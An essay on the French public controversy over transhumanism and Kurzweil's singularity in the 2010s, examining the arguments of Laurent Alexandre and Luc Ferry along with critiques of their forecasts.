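# The French controversy over transhumanism and the technological singularity in the 2010s

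## Background to the French debate

Transhumanism is the view that people can and should use technology to extend their health, lifespan and abilities beyond present human limits. It was publicly debated in France during the 2010s. A surgeon turned entrepreneur, a former education minister and a small association of activists argued, for different reasons, that the French should embrace, or at least accept, the use of technology to improve human beings. Several philosophers and a computer scientist answered them in books, broadcasts and public hearings. The debate combined two predictions, that technology would remake people and that machines would overtake them. Both predictions and much of the vocabulary drew heavily on American writers.

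*The Transhumanist FAQ* (Bostrom, 2003) gives the movement's own definition of transhumanism, which holds that fundamentally improving the human condition through technology is both possible and desirable. It lists the end of ageing and large gains in intelligence among the first aims. Some of the French critics accepted that such changes were possible but thought they would be a disaster.

A posthuman is a being so altered by technology, or so separate from biology, that it no longer counts as human. According to Bostrom, it could be an artificial intelligence with no biological past, a human mind copied onto a computer, or a biological person after a long series of smaller modifications. The FAQ also states that the word does not imply that ordinary humans will disappear.

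Enhancement means using medicine or technology to raise abilities above the normal level rather than to repair a defect. A cataract operation repairs sight, while an implant that let a healthy person see infrared light would enhance it. The usual French word is *augmentation*, though Rey (2019) notes in *L’avenir du transhumanisme* that the translation of "enhanced" is debatable and offers both *améliorés* (improved) and *augmentés*. Calling someone improved assumes that the change is for the better. Many philosophers approve of repair but not enhancement. Sorgner reports in *On Transhumanism* that the German philosophers Jürgen Habermas and Peter Sloterdijk both accept biotechnology as therapy but find it morally problematic as enhancement.

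### The American report of 2002

The organised transhumanist movement developed in the English-speaking world. The philosopher Max More gave it a libertarian form in the United States in the 1990s. In 1998 Nick Bostrom and David Pearce founded the World Transhumanist Association, which renamed itself Humanity+ ten years later. These were private initiatives, but in 2002 *Converging Technologies for Improving Human Performance* brought human enhancement into official research policy. Mihail Roco and William Sims Bainbridge edited the report, and the US National Science Foundation and Department of Commerce sponsored it.

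*Converging Technologies for Improving Human Performance* dealt with NBIC convergence, the predicted merging of nanotechnology, biotechnology, information technology and cognitive science. The molecules of a living cell and the smallest parts of a computer chip are similar in size when measured in nanometres, or billionths of a metre, so engineers might come to work on both with the same tools. They would use computing to design and control what they built, and they would learn from cognitive science how the mind works and where to intervene. The contributors looked forward to direct connections between brains and machines, a slower decline in old age and better performance from workers and soldiers.

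The US government continued the theme in a successor report in 2013. Dounot (2020), in *Les origines idéologiques du transhumanisme*, cites the report as calling convergence the fundamental principle of progress and listing "barriers to progress" together with ways of overcoming them. Dounot openly opposes transhumanism and picks quotations accordingly, but the wording does help explain why French critics saw a political programme where others saw a research agenda. Rey, also a critic, adds a commercial motive, arguing that new techniques that need a use appear every year and that improving human beings offers a market for them.

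### Kurzweil's road to 2045

The technological singularity is a predicted moment when machine intelligence passes human intelligence and change becomes too fast to foresee. In mathematics, a singularity is a point where a function breaks down, usually because its value tends to infinity (*Machines of Loving Grace*, 2025). The mathematician John von Neumann applied the term to the history of technology in the 1950s. In the 1960s, the British statistician I. J. Good argued that because designing machines is an intellectual task, a machine that surpassed people at every such task could design a better machine, which could then design a better one still. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) treated the arrival of superhuman intelligence as the defining feature of the singularity and expected it between 2005 and 2030.

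The version of the singularity that the French debated came from Ray Kurzweil, an American inventor whom Google hired in 2012. Kurzweil predicts that the singularity will occur in 2045, and he bases this prediction on Moore's law.

Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, first proposed a doubling every year. He revised this to every two years in 1975, according to the Computer History Museum's *1965*. Doubling every two years for twenty years multiplies the number of transistors by 2¹⁰, or 1,024, which takes a chip from a million transistors to about a billion. In *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil says the power of information technology doubles every year, which multiplies it by about a million over the same period. The two rates are compatible if, as Kurzweil holds, the smaller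 transistors also run twice as fast, because twice as many transistors at twice the speed gives a fourfold gain every two years.

Kurzweil (2001), in *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, plotted 49 twentieth-century calculating machines by how many operations per second a thousand dollars would buy. The points curved upwards on a scale where steady exponential growth appears as a straight line. Performance for a given price had doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and every year by the end of the century.

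Any single technology runs into limits, but Kurzweil argues that the growth continues because new technologies replace old ones. Each technology follows an S-curve, slow at first, then steep, then flat, and as one flattens out engineers turn to another. Electromechanical calculators gave way to relays, then vacuum tubes, then separate transistors, then integrated circuits, so Moore's law describes only the fifth technology in the series. Kurzweil expected Moore's law to end by 2019 and three-dimensional circuits to take over. The computer scientist Jean-Gabriel Ganascia would later strongly question whether four past replacements justify confidence in the next one.

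Kurzweil bases his "law of accelerating returns" on a small mathematical model, in which V is the computing power that a fixed sum buys and W is the stock of knowledge about how to build computers. He assumes that power is proportional to knowledge, V = aW, and that computers add to knowledge in proportion to their power, dW/dt = bV. Together, these give dW/dt = abW, whose solution is exponential growth. If spending on computers also grows exponentially, the growth rate itself rises exponentially. (The final formula in Kurzweil's essay has only the square of time in its exponent, which gives slower growth, but the equations do yield the stronger result.) These results depend on better computers helping people design better computers at a constant rate of return, and the model gives no independent reason to think that this rate will hold.

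Kurzweil then estimates the brain's capacity by multiplying 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations per second in each connection, which gives 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second. He forecast that a thousand dollars would buy this much computing power around 2023. If computing power per dollar doubles every year, even an error of a factor of a hundred in the estimate moves the date by less than seven years.

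Kurzweil writes that hardware equal to the brain's is "necessary but not sufficient" for human-level intelligence. The software is to come from studying the brain. In his account, scanners gain resolution exponentially, researchers turn the scans into working models of one brain region after another, and engineers copy the methods they find. On this basis he expected machines to match human abilities by 2029. They would then quickly surpass them, because machines can copy what they have learned to one another, run much faster than neurons and redesign themselves.

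AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* (2015) reconstructs from Kurzweil's book the calculation behind his date of 2045 for the Singularity. In the early 2030s, a thousand dollars would buy about 10¹⁷ calculations per second, and the world would spend around a trillion dollars a year on computing. That spending would add 10²⁶ calculations per second of new capacity each year, roughly Kurzweil's figure for all living human brains together. He places the Singularity later, in the mid-2040s, when a thousand dollars would buy 10²⁶ calculations per second and a year's new machines would have a billion times the capacity of all human brains. Kurzweil judges that only this would be a profound enough rupture.

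AI Impacts found no clear reason to set the threshold at a billion times human capacity, when parity might already be disruptive. It also points out that Kurzweil never compares progress in software with progress in hardware, so the two may not arrive together. Kurzweil's date also depends on doublings becoming more frequent. Going from 10¹⁷ to 10²⁶ takes thirty doublings, which he fits into about fourteen years, or one every six months or so. At a steady doubling every year, they would take until the early 2060s; at the two-year pace of Moore's law, until the 2090s.

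Those who believe in the date also disagree about what will follow it. Vinge wrote that the human era would end. Kurzweil foresees people merging with the machines through tiny robots in the bloodstream and the brain, and a civilisation that remains human in a wider sense of the word. This merger ties the singularity to transhumanism. The two ideas are otherwise separable, since someone could want longer lives and better memories without expecting a singularity in 2045.

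### A word with a French past

The word *transhumanisme* was in use in France before the Second World War, although the later debate drew on American sources. Dard and Moatti (2016), in *Aux origines du mot transhumanisme*, found it in a lecture given at Pontigny in Burgundy on 28 May 1939 by Jean Coutrot, an engineer who wanted to organise the economy and society on rational lines. Coutrot had not settled what it meant. He used it both for a way of bringing different psychological types of people together and for a sort of roof over the various existing humanisms. He also used it in a sense close to the modern one, that man has changed, can be changed and will change again, and that a future science of man should help to understand the process. That August, in a letter to the surgeon and Nobel laureate Alexis Carrel, he called the word an "indispensable neologism".

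Pierre Teilhard de Chardin, a Jesuit and palaeontologist, wrote in 1949 of each person's chance to "trans-humanise" himself, with a religious end in view. Many accounts credit the British biologist Julian Huxley with inventing the term "transhumanism" in 1927. Dard and Moatti show that this date comes from confusing two editions of the same book, and that Huxley used the word in a lecture of 1951. Coutrot was a friend of Julian's brother, the novelist Aldous Huxley, so the word may have passed from French into English or the reverse. Coutrot was not strictly the first to print it, since Dounot found a single use, without a definition, in a French philosophical review of 1900.

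Alexandre Moatti, an engineer and historian of science, went further in *Aux racines du transhumanisme* (2020), arguing that the movement, as well as the word, had roots in France between 1930 and 1980. Deprez disputes this claim in a respectful review, *A French History of Transhumanism*. Moatti counts as transhumanist any discourse that describes or implies another kind of human being, and Deprez objects that this definition would include even the Pythagoreans. Deprez also faults Moatti for reducing the present movement to More's libertarian version and leaving out the technoprogressives, transhumanists who want enhancement to be safe, publicly debated and open to all. The criticism of the definition seems right, because a shared word and a shared hope of a new man do not show that the present movement descends from these earlier French thinkers. Coutrot's own uncertainty about his term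 makes that descent harder to establish.

### The controversy from 2009 to 2017

The public argument can be dated fairly clearly to 2009, when Jean-Michel Besnier, a philosopher at the Sorbonne, published *Demain les posthumains* ("Tomorrow the Posthumans"). Some references give 2010, the date of a later edition. The book's subtitle, which translates as "Does the future still need us?", resembles the title of "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us", a 2000 essay by the American computer scientist Bill Joy. In *Malédiction des objets absents*, a study from inside the French transhumanist movement, Dorthe (2019) dates sustained attention from the media and universities to about the same time.

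Laurent Alexandre, a surgeon who had founded the health website Doctissimo, published *La Mort de la mort* ("The Death of Death") in 2011. The book discusses how new medical technology would affect the human lifespan. Deprez calls it a classic of French transhumanist literature.

In 2014 the international transhumanist conference TransVision met in Paris, hosted by the Association française transhumaniste, or Technoprog, a group of technoprogressive activists that had been organising for some years. Dorthe observes, however, that participants in the debate seldom treated transhumanism as a movement of activists with their own associations and preferred to attribute it vaguely to distant powers such as Silicon Valley.

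Three books published in 2016 presented the main positions. Luc Ferry, a philosopher and former minister of education, published *La Révolution transhumaniste*. Marc Roux and Didier Cœurnelle, two leading members of the association, set out its programme in *Technoprog*. Alexandre and Besnier, who agreed on very little, discussed twelve questions in *Les robots font-ils l'amour ?* ("Do Robots Make Love?"). Béatrice Jousset-Couturier still described France as "hermetic" to transhumanism that year, in an introduction to the subject with a preface by Ferry.

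The philosopher Bernard Stiegler had been developing a general theory of technology since the 1990s. His arguments entered the debate largely through other writers rather than through any one book of his own.

In 2017 the debate's emphasis moved from the body to machines. Ganascia attacked Kurzweil's prediction in *Le mythe de la Singularité*. He taught computer science at the Pierre and Marie Curie University in Paris and worked on artificial intelligence. The tone of the debate was not always scholarly. Rey recalls that Alexandre, at a technology fair that June, spoke of old men who could no longer get an erection. Rey thinks Alexandre would put philosophers who are gloomy about the future in that category. Later that year Alexandre published *La Guerre des intelligences* ("The War of Intelligences"), on the competition between human brains and artificial intelligence.

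## Laurent Alexandre's case for racing ahead

Laurent Alexandre trained as a urological surgeon but soon gave up surgery. He took a business degree and then graduated from the École nationale d'administration (ENA), the school that trained France's senior civil servants. In 2000 he and Claude Malhuret founded Doctissimo, which the media group Lagardère later bought. Le Quotidien du Médecin's *Portrait d'un transhumaniste iconoclaste* puts the price at 140 million euros and Alexandre's share at half. He then bought DNAVision, a Belgian company that sequences genomes for drug firms and researchers.

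The general public hardly knew Alexandre before *La Mort de la mort* came out in April 2011. In October 2012 he gave an eleven-minute talk at TEDxParis on the retreat of death, which Dorthe found had passed 1.3 million views by September 2018. A video of his speech on artificial intelligence at a parliamentary hearing in January 2017, a single fixed shot of about twenty minutes, reached a million views on Facebook in a week, according to L'Obs' *10 choses à savoir sur Laurent Alexandre, gourou de l'intelligence artificielle* (2017). L'Obs put him among the speakers who could charge between 5,000 and 12,000 euros a lecture. Dorthe thinks the media, more than the book, made him an expert. In the book, he seldom argues from medical authority and writes as a well-read man reporting things his readers could have looked up.

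### From cures to a race

Alexandre's argument starts from NBIC convergence. The acronym appears 142 times in the 400-odd pages of *La Mort de la mort*, although Dorthe notes that Alexandre never cites the American report of 2002. The technology that matters most to him is DNA sequencing, which his company sells. In *Les robots font-ils l'amour ?*, a dialogue with Besnier (Alexandre and Besnier, 2016), he says that the cost of sequencing fell by a factor of three million in ten years. That would mean a halving every five or six months, whereas Moore's law gives a 32-fold gain over a decade. The figure seems to come from dividing the total cost of the Human Genome Project, about three billion dollars, by the price of a thousand-dollar genome, so it overstates the pace. But sequencing did get cheaper much faster than chips did for several years.

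Alexandre argues that cheap genome sequencing changes medicine because it produces more data than a doctor can read. *Pour une intelligence artificielle maîtrisée, utile et démystifiée* reproduces the figures he gave at the 2017 hearing (de Ganay and Gillot, 2017). One patient's genome comes to about twenty terabytes of raw data and differs from the reference genome in two million places, not all of them signs of disease. In his view, nobody can weigh that in a fifteen-minute consultation, so algorithms will make the decisions and the ethical choices will be built into the software.

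He expects much longer lives to follow. In *Selon le Dr Laurent Alexandre, les nouveaux acteurs de la médecine vont tuer la mort*, an interview with the doctors' newspaper Le Quotidien du Médecin, he said that a person who ages by a year comes only nine months closer to death, meaning that life expectancy rises by three months a year. He predicted several extra decades of life by 2050, ordinary lifespans of 200 years, and a thousand years for a few. Three months a year adds less than nine years over thirty-five years, so his forecast requires a sharp acceleration. French gains have instead been slower since then, at about one year for women and two for men between 2010 and 2024.

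In Le Quotidien du Médecin's *Une étude absurde selon le Dr Laurent Alexandre*, Alexandre compares a study of the ceiling on human lifespan to a calculation made in 1830 that nothing on land could ever outrun a galloping horse. His point is that both leave out new technology. The comparison is fair in that an observed ceiling may only reflect existing methods, but it gives no reason to expect better ones this century.

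Alexandre's next argument, that people will want these technologies, is stronger. Age-related macular degeneration destroys the centre of the retina, and he says it will affect one French person in three. Few people would refuse an implant that prevented blindness. His harder example is prenatal testing. By his figure, 97 per cent of fetuses with Down's syndrome are aborted. Couples made these decisions individually, under social pressure, and Alexandre says he regrets the result. He calls the process a eugenic "toboggan", a slide that people get onto without noticing. A simple blood test now removes one of the last restraints, the small risk that amniocentesis causes a miscarriage. *In vitro* fertilisation then lets parents choose the best embryo instead of rejecting the worst, and discarding an embryo in a dish troubles people less than an abortion.

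On this slope the line between repair and enhancement disappears. Alexandre asks Besnier whether, in 2080, the state will imprison blind people who want an artificial retina that sees better than a natural one. He adds that a vaccinated person is already an enhanced person. These examples show how blurred the line is, but a blurred line can still be used. Speed limits are useful even though there is no sharp boundary between safe and dangerous speeds. Alexandre drew such a line himself in a 2018 debate with the biologist Jacques Testart, where he allowed that IVF can be a tool for medicine or for augmentation, according to Gènéthique's *Jacques Testart vs Laurent Alexandre* (2018).

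Alexandre also argues from international competition. He reminds Besnier that Chinese scientists had already edited the genes of 86 human embryos (in 2015; the book prints 2016), and he cites polls in which Chinese respondents are far more willing than the French to raise their children's intelligence. In his view, countries that did so would gain a huge advantage in a knowledge economy, and the eugenic ones "would quickly become the masters". To show how large the advantage could be, he cites an estimate, which he credits to Nick Bostrom, that embryo selection could raise a nation's IQ by 60 points in a few decades. Bostrom's 2014 calculation with Carl Shulman gave a much smaller gain for what parents could actually do, about eleven points from choosing the best of ten embryos. A gain of 60 took five successive generations of selection, which would fit into a few decades only if laboratories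 could turn embryos' cells into eggs and sperm, and no one could do that with human cells in 2016.

Alexandre concludes that France must "charge into" the NBIC technologies so that it can help set international red lines. A country that abstains, in his view, will live under rules written by others. He therefore attacks the precautionary principle, the rule that serious but uncertain risks justify preventive action, as a "precautionary delirium" and a Pavlovian reflex against technology.

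### The tsunami and the Maginot line

Alexandre's favourite image for the genomic revolution is the tsunami that struck the coasts of the Indian Ocean in December 2004. He writes that the revolution will be as violent and as merciless to the established order, but that people can see it coming and will have no excuse for being unprepared. He compares prohibitions to the Maginot line, the fortifications that France built in the 1930s and that the German army went round in 1940. He argues that legislators are always one war behind and that bans fall at the first assault.

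Alexandre's argument is that a French ban does not apply abroad. Couples who cannot use a surrogate mother in France go to another country and come home with a child, and the state then has to deal with the situation. Alexandre expects owners to go abroad for enhanced pets too, since some territory will always be willing to sell, and he sees no reason why parents would not do the same for their children. In a 2017 magazine debate summarised by Gènéthique, he called this practice "transhumanist nomadism".

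Surrogacy is weaker evidence than Alexandre suggests. A ban that determined and well-off people can evade may still keep a practice rare, and it still determines what public hospitals offer. The tsunami is a worse analogy, because a wave arrives whether or not anybody pays for it. Marie-Claire Carrère-Gée, who chaired a government advisory council on employment, made this objection to him at the 2017 hearing. She said engineers had known for years how to automate supermarket tills, but shops had still not finished doing it. How fast a technique spreads depends on whether it makes money and on social and ethical choices. Alexandre protested that he had called the future unpredictable and had no certainties, but this is hard to reconcile with a book in which he writes that history is already almost written.

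### Three forecasts for 2025

In the dialogue with Besnier, Alexandre attached a date to three of his medical forecasts, and the date has now passed.

He admitted that the electronic retinas of 2016 gave poor sight. But chips and sensors were improving steadily, and he hoped that implants with some tens of thousands of pixels, giving real visual comfort, would be ready before 2025. The most successful implant by the end of 2025, PRIMA, had 378 pixels. It is a chip two millimetres wide that surgeons slide under the retina, and it works with a camera mounted on a pair of glasses. In trial results published in October 2025, 26 of the 32 patients followed for a year had gained a useful amount of vision, and many could read letters again. An implant now helps people with the disease he named, using perhaps a fiftieth of the pixels he expected, but it is far from the better-than-natural eye in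 his argument about 2080. Commercial problems as well as physical limits held the technology back. Second Sight, the maker of an earlier implant, abandoned the product around 2019 and left some 350 users with unsupported hardware in their eyes.

His second forecast was that stem-cell treatment of the human retina would be operational around 2025. At the end of that year, patients in Europe and the United States could get it only in clinical trials, though some early results were encouraging. He gave no date for gene therapy, but he had pointed to an experiment that partly restored the sight of three patients with Leber congenital amaurosis, a rare inherited blindness. American regulators approved a gene therapy for one form of that disease in 2017.

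The third was that sequencing a fetus's whole genome from the mother's blood would become widespread before 2025, so that doctors could screen every pregnancy for thousands of diseases. Blood tests for Down's syndrome and a few other chromosomal disorders did become routine in France and many other countries, but reading the whole genome this way remained a research technique. Only a small part of the DNA in a pregnant woman's blood comes from the fetus, and it is in fragments. Even with a perfect sequence, doctors often cannot tell how a rare variant will affect a child.

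All three forecasts missed their date, though none was absurd. Alexandre's mistake seems to have been extrapolating from chips and sequencing machines, whose prices had collapsed, to treatments that also need surgery, years of trials and someone who can interpret the result. The costs of those do not halve every two years. The urgency of the rest of his case comes from the dates. If a wave is due in 2080 and not in 2025, the French have time for much of the deliberation he thinks they must skip.

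### *La Guerre des intelligences*

Alexandre's explanation of why people accept technology changed from their desire to live in *La Mort de la mort* to their fear of becoming useless in *La Guerre des intelligences*, published six years later.

At the hearing in January 2017, Alexandre argued that artificial intelligence is a new kind of capital that costs next to nothing compared with a human brain. Robots are expensive and mostly replace unskilled workers, he said, but software can replace highly skilled ones. He expected it to overtake the best radiologists before 2030. He called himself a centre-left follower of Schumpeter, the economist of creative destruction, and was sure that people would invent new occupations, so he did not predict the end of work. But he thought the new jobs would go to people who complement the machines, and that by 2050 everyone else would be unemployed or in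 a subsidised job. He rejected a universal basic income as suicidal because it would pay those people not to compete.

To show how far value had moved from labour to brains, Alexandre told the hearing that the founders of WhatsApp had created 23 billion dollars in four years, twice as much as 130,000 car workers at PSA had created in a century. The comparison is striking but nearly worthless, because the price of a company measures the profits its owners hope for. It doesn't include a century of wages or the cars that people drove.

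Alexandre thinks schools should be preparing children for this but cannot. Luc Picard (2018) summarizes his argument in a review of *La Guerre des Intelligences*. In this argument, intelligence is "the mother of all inequalities", and people with a very high IQ live fourteen years longer than people with a low one. DNA determines at least half of a person's intelligence, and home and school account for the rest. Alexandre concludes that everything happens before birth and that school is an obsolete technology. From the 2030s, the IQ needed to compete with machines may climb steeply.

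Genetics is the weak point of this argument. Heritability measures how much of the difference between people in a given population goes with differences in their genes. It does not measure how much of one person's intelligence comes from genes, or show what better schooling could achieve. Alexandre's own evidence points to the environment. According to Picard, he reports that the average French IQ fell by four points between 1990 and 2009, and that latrines raise a population's IQ as surely as schooling does, because they prevent infections that damage children's brains. A population's genes change too little in nineteen years to explain that fall, and latrines do not affect them. In April 2018 the geneticist Axel Kahn and twenty other researchers published a protest in *Le Monde* against Alexandre's claims about inherited intelligence.

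If school fails, the remaining option is to raise intelligence directly. Alexandre fears that humanity will split into two groups, one with an extremely high IQ and the other mentally deficient by comparison, living on a welfare payment for the cognitively inferior. He argues that biological intelligence must therefore be democratised as artificial intelligence is industrialised. There is a real egalitarian argument for this, since if enhancement is coming anyway, leaving it to the market means the rich get it first, which a public programme might prevent.

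Genetic selection, however, is much too slow to win the race Alexandre describes. A person selected as an embryo in 2030 would look for a first job around 2050, the year by which he expects the sorting to be over, and by his own account machines would have been improving exponentially all the while. Brain implants could in principle work on people already alive, which may be why he so often cites Elon Musk's plan for them. But in 2016 and 2017, no implant raised a healthy person's intelligence.

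### After ChatGPT

Alexandre rewrote the book when ChatGPT appeared. The new edition is *La guerre des intelligences* (2023), and a Brazilian translation appeared as *A guerra das inteligências na era do ChatGPT* (2024). His main theses are still that school is obsolete and that the taboo on IQ is suicidal, and he now adds that moratoria on technology will not hold.

Alexandre now adds a timetable for schools. He expects them to change first between 2025 and 2040, when machines will teach each child individually. Between 2040 and 2060, the "transhumanist school" will move from teaching brains to enhancing them. By then he expects an enforceable right to intelligence, and he calls neuro-enhancement the vaccine of the twenty-first century. He had already used the vaccine comparison on Besnier, but here it also suggests a public duty. He wants to equalise intelligence in order to preserve democracy,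 and says that the Piketty of 2060 will be a neurobiologist rather than a tax specialist. He concedes, however, that inequality will rise sharply before it falls.

Alexandre sets out three scenarios, which are a great conservative leap backwards, an international race for intelligence modelled on the arms race, and a "neuro-dictatorship". He takes the danger of neuro-dictatorship seriously. He argues for preserving the real world and the physical body, and wants connection to the machine to remain optional. He now opposes environmentalists as well as bioconservatives, and much of the new edition attacks environmentalists, whom he accuses of making Europe's technological lag irreversible.

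In 2025 he and the essayist Olivier Babeau published *Ne faites plus d'études* ("Stop Studying"). In Nicolas de Pape's *Laurent Alexandre*, an interview for the Belgian site 21News, he says that universities are sending young people to the slaughter because their courses no longer match the jobs that exist, and that they admitted students who were not clever or brave enough. He recommends teaching oneself, taking very short courses and learning to direct several AI systems together, and says that at eighteen he would start a company at once. At the 2017 hearing he had asked politicians for decades of work on schools and vocational training, so that people at every skill level could complement the machines, but by 2025 he was advising those who could to leave the education system.

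### Forecaster or advocate

Alexandre firmly rejects the label "transhumanist", but few others agree with him. The CNRS Le Journal article *Transhumanisme* calls him a "zealous apostle" of the movement, and Kahn called him its propagandist. French transhumanist activists liked his first book but found him an awkward ally.

Alexandre has some grounds for keeping his distance from transhumanists. In *La Mort de la mort* he describes them kindly, even calling them left-wing egalitarians, but he also warns that a transhuman would live under an illusion of omnipotence and that people go mad when everything is possible, which committed transhumanists seldom write. He is also more cautious than Kurzweil about the singularity, which he leaves to "certain futurologists", and he considers its date secondary.

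Dorthe, who read the two side by side, still found that Alexandre had borrowed heavily from Kurzweil. The borrowings include the nanorobots that will enter the brain and the extension of Moore's law to one field after another. Alexandre also uses the phrase "Humanity 2.0", the title of the French edition of *The Singularity Is Near*, but attributes it to the vocabulary of the web. He names Kurzweil three times in the book, each time as a pope or prophet of transhumanism and never as the source of an idea. Dorthe suspects that French readers would have received the book differently if someone had traced the borrowings. Many instead took Alexandre for a neutral expert who could explain what California was preparing for them.

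Refusing the label also helps Alexandre argue his case. As a forecaster rather than an advocate, he only has to show that enhancement is coming, not that it is good, and he can regret parts of it, such as the return of eugenics, while recommending that France hurry. Dorthe's main objection starts from this stance. Alexandre says that the lack of debate is the greatest danger, but he also says that the outcome is inevitable, which leaves it unclear what people are supposed to debate. The only alternative he offers is frugality and candlelight. He wants a "lobby of the future" to draw red lines, but Dorthe could find no line in the book and no institution that might enforce one.

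The best reply open to Alexandre is that even if enhancement is inevitable, people can still decide who owns the artificial intelligence systems, who pays for enhancement and whether anyone may refuse it. At the 2017 hearing he called the regulation and policing of AI an immense political debate, and he thought sovereignty and schooling more urgent than fantasies about conscious machines.

This answers a good part of the objection. It does not save the argument for red lines, because if prohibitions always fail, international ones fail too, and having a say in drafting them is worth nothing. Alexandre could avoid this problem by claiming only that bans by a single country fail. His examples support that claim, since they show people crossing a border to get what their own country forbids. If every important country enforced the same rule, those people would have nowhere to go. But then the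 change would no longer be inevitable, because it would depend on whether governments could agree. If France raced ahead in order to be heard, it would also give every other country another reason to race.

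## Luc Ferry's case for regulated enhancement

Luc Ferry also wanted the French to accept enhancement, but he argued from moral philosophy rather than from competition with China. He made his name in 1985 with *La Pensée 68*, written with Alain Renaut, which attacked the anti-humanism of French philosophers of the 1960s. He is a secular humanist who believes that people can find moral rules and meaning in their lives without God, because they are free. In *Le Nouvel Ordre écologique* (1992) he criticised deep ecologists for giving nature its own moral standing. He was minister of education from 2002 to 2004, when parliament banned conspicuous religious symbols in state schools.

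Ferry wrote *La Révolution transhumaniste* (Plon, 2016) for general readers, many of whom had never heard of transhumanism, and included an appendix explaining the basic terms. He opens with the Chinese embryo experiment that Alexandre also used, and wrongly complains that Chinese secrecy prevents anyone from knowing whether the embryos were viable or what the results were. The team had reported both in the journal *Protein & Cell*. The embryos could not have become babies, and the intended repair worked in only a few of them.

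Ferry refuses to declare himself for or against transhumanism. He considers talk of a "transhumanist nightmare" as stupid as talk of transhumanist salvation, because the science and the ideologies around it should be judged separately.

### Transhumanism without the posthuman

Ferry's position depends on separating transhumanism from posthumanism. In 2016 he framed the difference as whether a technique makes human beings better by making them more human, or dehumanises them and perhaps produces a new species. He accepts medicine that enhances people as well as repairing them, lengthens healthy life and corrects bad genetic luck. He sees this as continuing the humanist idea that people can always improve themselves. The clearest example of what Ferry rejects is the future Kurzweil envisions, in which people merge with their machines.

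In *À quoi bon vivre deux cents ans ?* (2019), Ferry ties posthumanism to the hypothesis of strong artificial intelligence, meaning a machine that has consciousness and emotions rather than one that merely performs tasks well. *Qu'est-ce que le transhumanisme ?* (2023) gives his fullest account of the reasoning behind that hypothesis. Those who accept the hypothesis are materialists who hold that mind and brain are the same thing. They believe consciousness has already emerged once from inanimate matter, so they expect a sufficiently complex network of artificial neurons to produce it again.

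Ferry calls one posthumanist argument, that a person whose brain is destroyed stops thinking, both strong and stupid. He says he does not believe its conclusion for a second, but he offers no rebuttal in the article. His humanism probably explains why he rejects it. If freedom sets people apart from nature, a machine that only obeys physical laws cannot have it. But brains obey physical laws too, so he would need to explain why the same reasoning does not count against human freedom. He also has a tactical reason for rejecting posthumanism, since he thinks critics dwell on the idea of copying minds to USB sticks because it is easy to refute.

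The distinction fits the movement's own history badly. Bostrom's FAQ counts copied minds among its posthumans, and it treats becoming posthuman as something a transhumanist might reasonably want. Ferry partly acknowledges this by calling his transhumanism an "ideal type", a sociological term for a deliberately simplified model, and he dismisses the rest of the movement as a tiny fringe. Kurzweil is hard to describe as part of a fringe after Google hired him.

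The line cannot be drawn between flesh and electronics either. One of Ferry's main examples is retinitis pigmentosa, an inherited disease that gradually blinds people and affects about 40,000 in France. A German firm had developed a chip that surgeons implant behind the retina to turn light into electrical signals. An Englishwoman blind since childhood, who had never seen her two daughters' faces, said she felt like a child on Christmas Day after the operation. Ferry overstates how much sight the chip restored, but he recognizes that what began as therapy ended by joining a person to a machine, and he approves. His real criterion seems to be whether a living human being remains to benefit. This is defensible, but it excludes much less than the word "biological" would suggest.

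### Living to 150

Ferry sees prolonging youth as the central aim of transhumanism. He distinguishes this from the rise in life expectancy, which came largely from preventing early deaths and did not change the maximum lifespan; the record is still Jeanne Calment's 122 years. The first aim would be for people to live 130 to 150 years in good health.

The opponent Ferry takes most seriously here is Cicero, who wrote in his dialogue on old age that nature had arranged the stages of life well and that a wise person accepts the last one, as fruit ripens and falls. Ferry answers with Rousseau's idea of perfectibility. Animals live by instinct and acquire little, whereas human beings keep learning and changing all their lives. If this capacity makes people human, and in old age they gradually lose what they have acquired, then ageing damages their humanity as well as their comfort. Rousseau wrote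 that an old person can sink lower than an animal, which acquired nothing and so has nothing to lose. Ferry concludes that prolonging youth protects the humanity that critics of enhancement say they are defending.

This is a good argument for staying healthy but a weaker one for Ferry's hope that longer lives would make humanity less stupid and less savage. Many people with healthy brains stop learning at forty. Rousseau is also an awkward ally, because in the same *Discourse on Inequality* he calls perfectibility the source of all human misfortunes.

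In the 2016 book, Ferry raises the common worry that very long lives would be boring. He asks whether people who lived for centuries would still want to work, fall in love or have children, and observes that a book or film with no end would hardly make sense. He replies that those who love life would find ingenious ways to cope. That is only a hope, but the comparison with an endless book does not apply to his more modest aim of a 150-year life, which would still end.

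It is unclear whether any of this is possible. The geneticist Axel Kahn had warned that the body is a whole, and that improving one part usually causes serious trouble elsewhere. In 2016 Ferry conceded that research had made progress in fungi and fruit flies but not in people. He then shifted the burden of proof by asking who could say that a large extension of life would never be possible. Nobody can rule it out, but that doesn't show how likely it is.

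By 2023 Ferry had a better example in the work of Shinya Yamanaka, who won a Nobel Prize in 2012 for turning ordinary adult cells back into stem cells able to form any tissue. Ferry concludes that cells can be made younger, which is broadly right. But a fully reprogrammed cell also loses its identity as skin or muscle, and when researchers fully reprogrammed cells inside living mice, the animals developed tumours, so a treatment for ageing would have to stop the process partway.

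### Answering Fukuyama, Sandel and Habermas

Ferry complained in 2016 that foreign thinkers had understood the importance of the subject before the French, and he named Francis Fukuyama, Michael Sandel and Jürgen Habermas. Fukuyama and Sandel sat on President George W. Bush's council on bioethics. All three thinkers oppose much of what Ferry accepts. He names none of them in his 2023 article, but the principles he sets out there answer each of them.

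Fukuyama, an American political scientist, nominated transhumanism in 2004 as one of the world's most dangerous ideas. Dorthe thinks this did more for the movement's visibility than anything its members had done. Fukuyama wrote that environmentalism had taught people humility towards the natural world and that they needed the same humility towards human nature. Ferry had rejected the environmental half of this comparison in 1992. He argues that nature is no moral guide because natural selection eliminates the weak, as when an antelope with a broken leg is the first to be eaten. He considers pensions, free health care and protection for disabled people unnatural, and counts them among humanity's finest inventions.

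Ferry's argument works against reverence for nature, but Fukuyama also makes a political argument. He thinks equal rights rest on an essence all human beings share, and he fears enhanced people would claim more rights than the rest. A humanist can reply that rights rest on freedom rather than on particular genes, so a person with edited genes has the same rights as anyone else. This settles the question of principle, but equal rights would not stop enhanced people from having more power.

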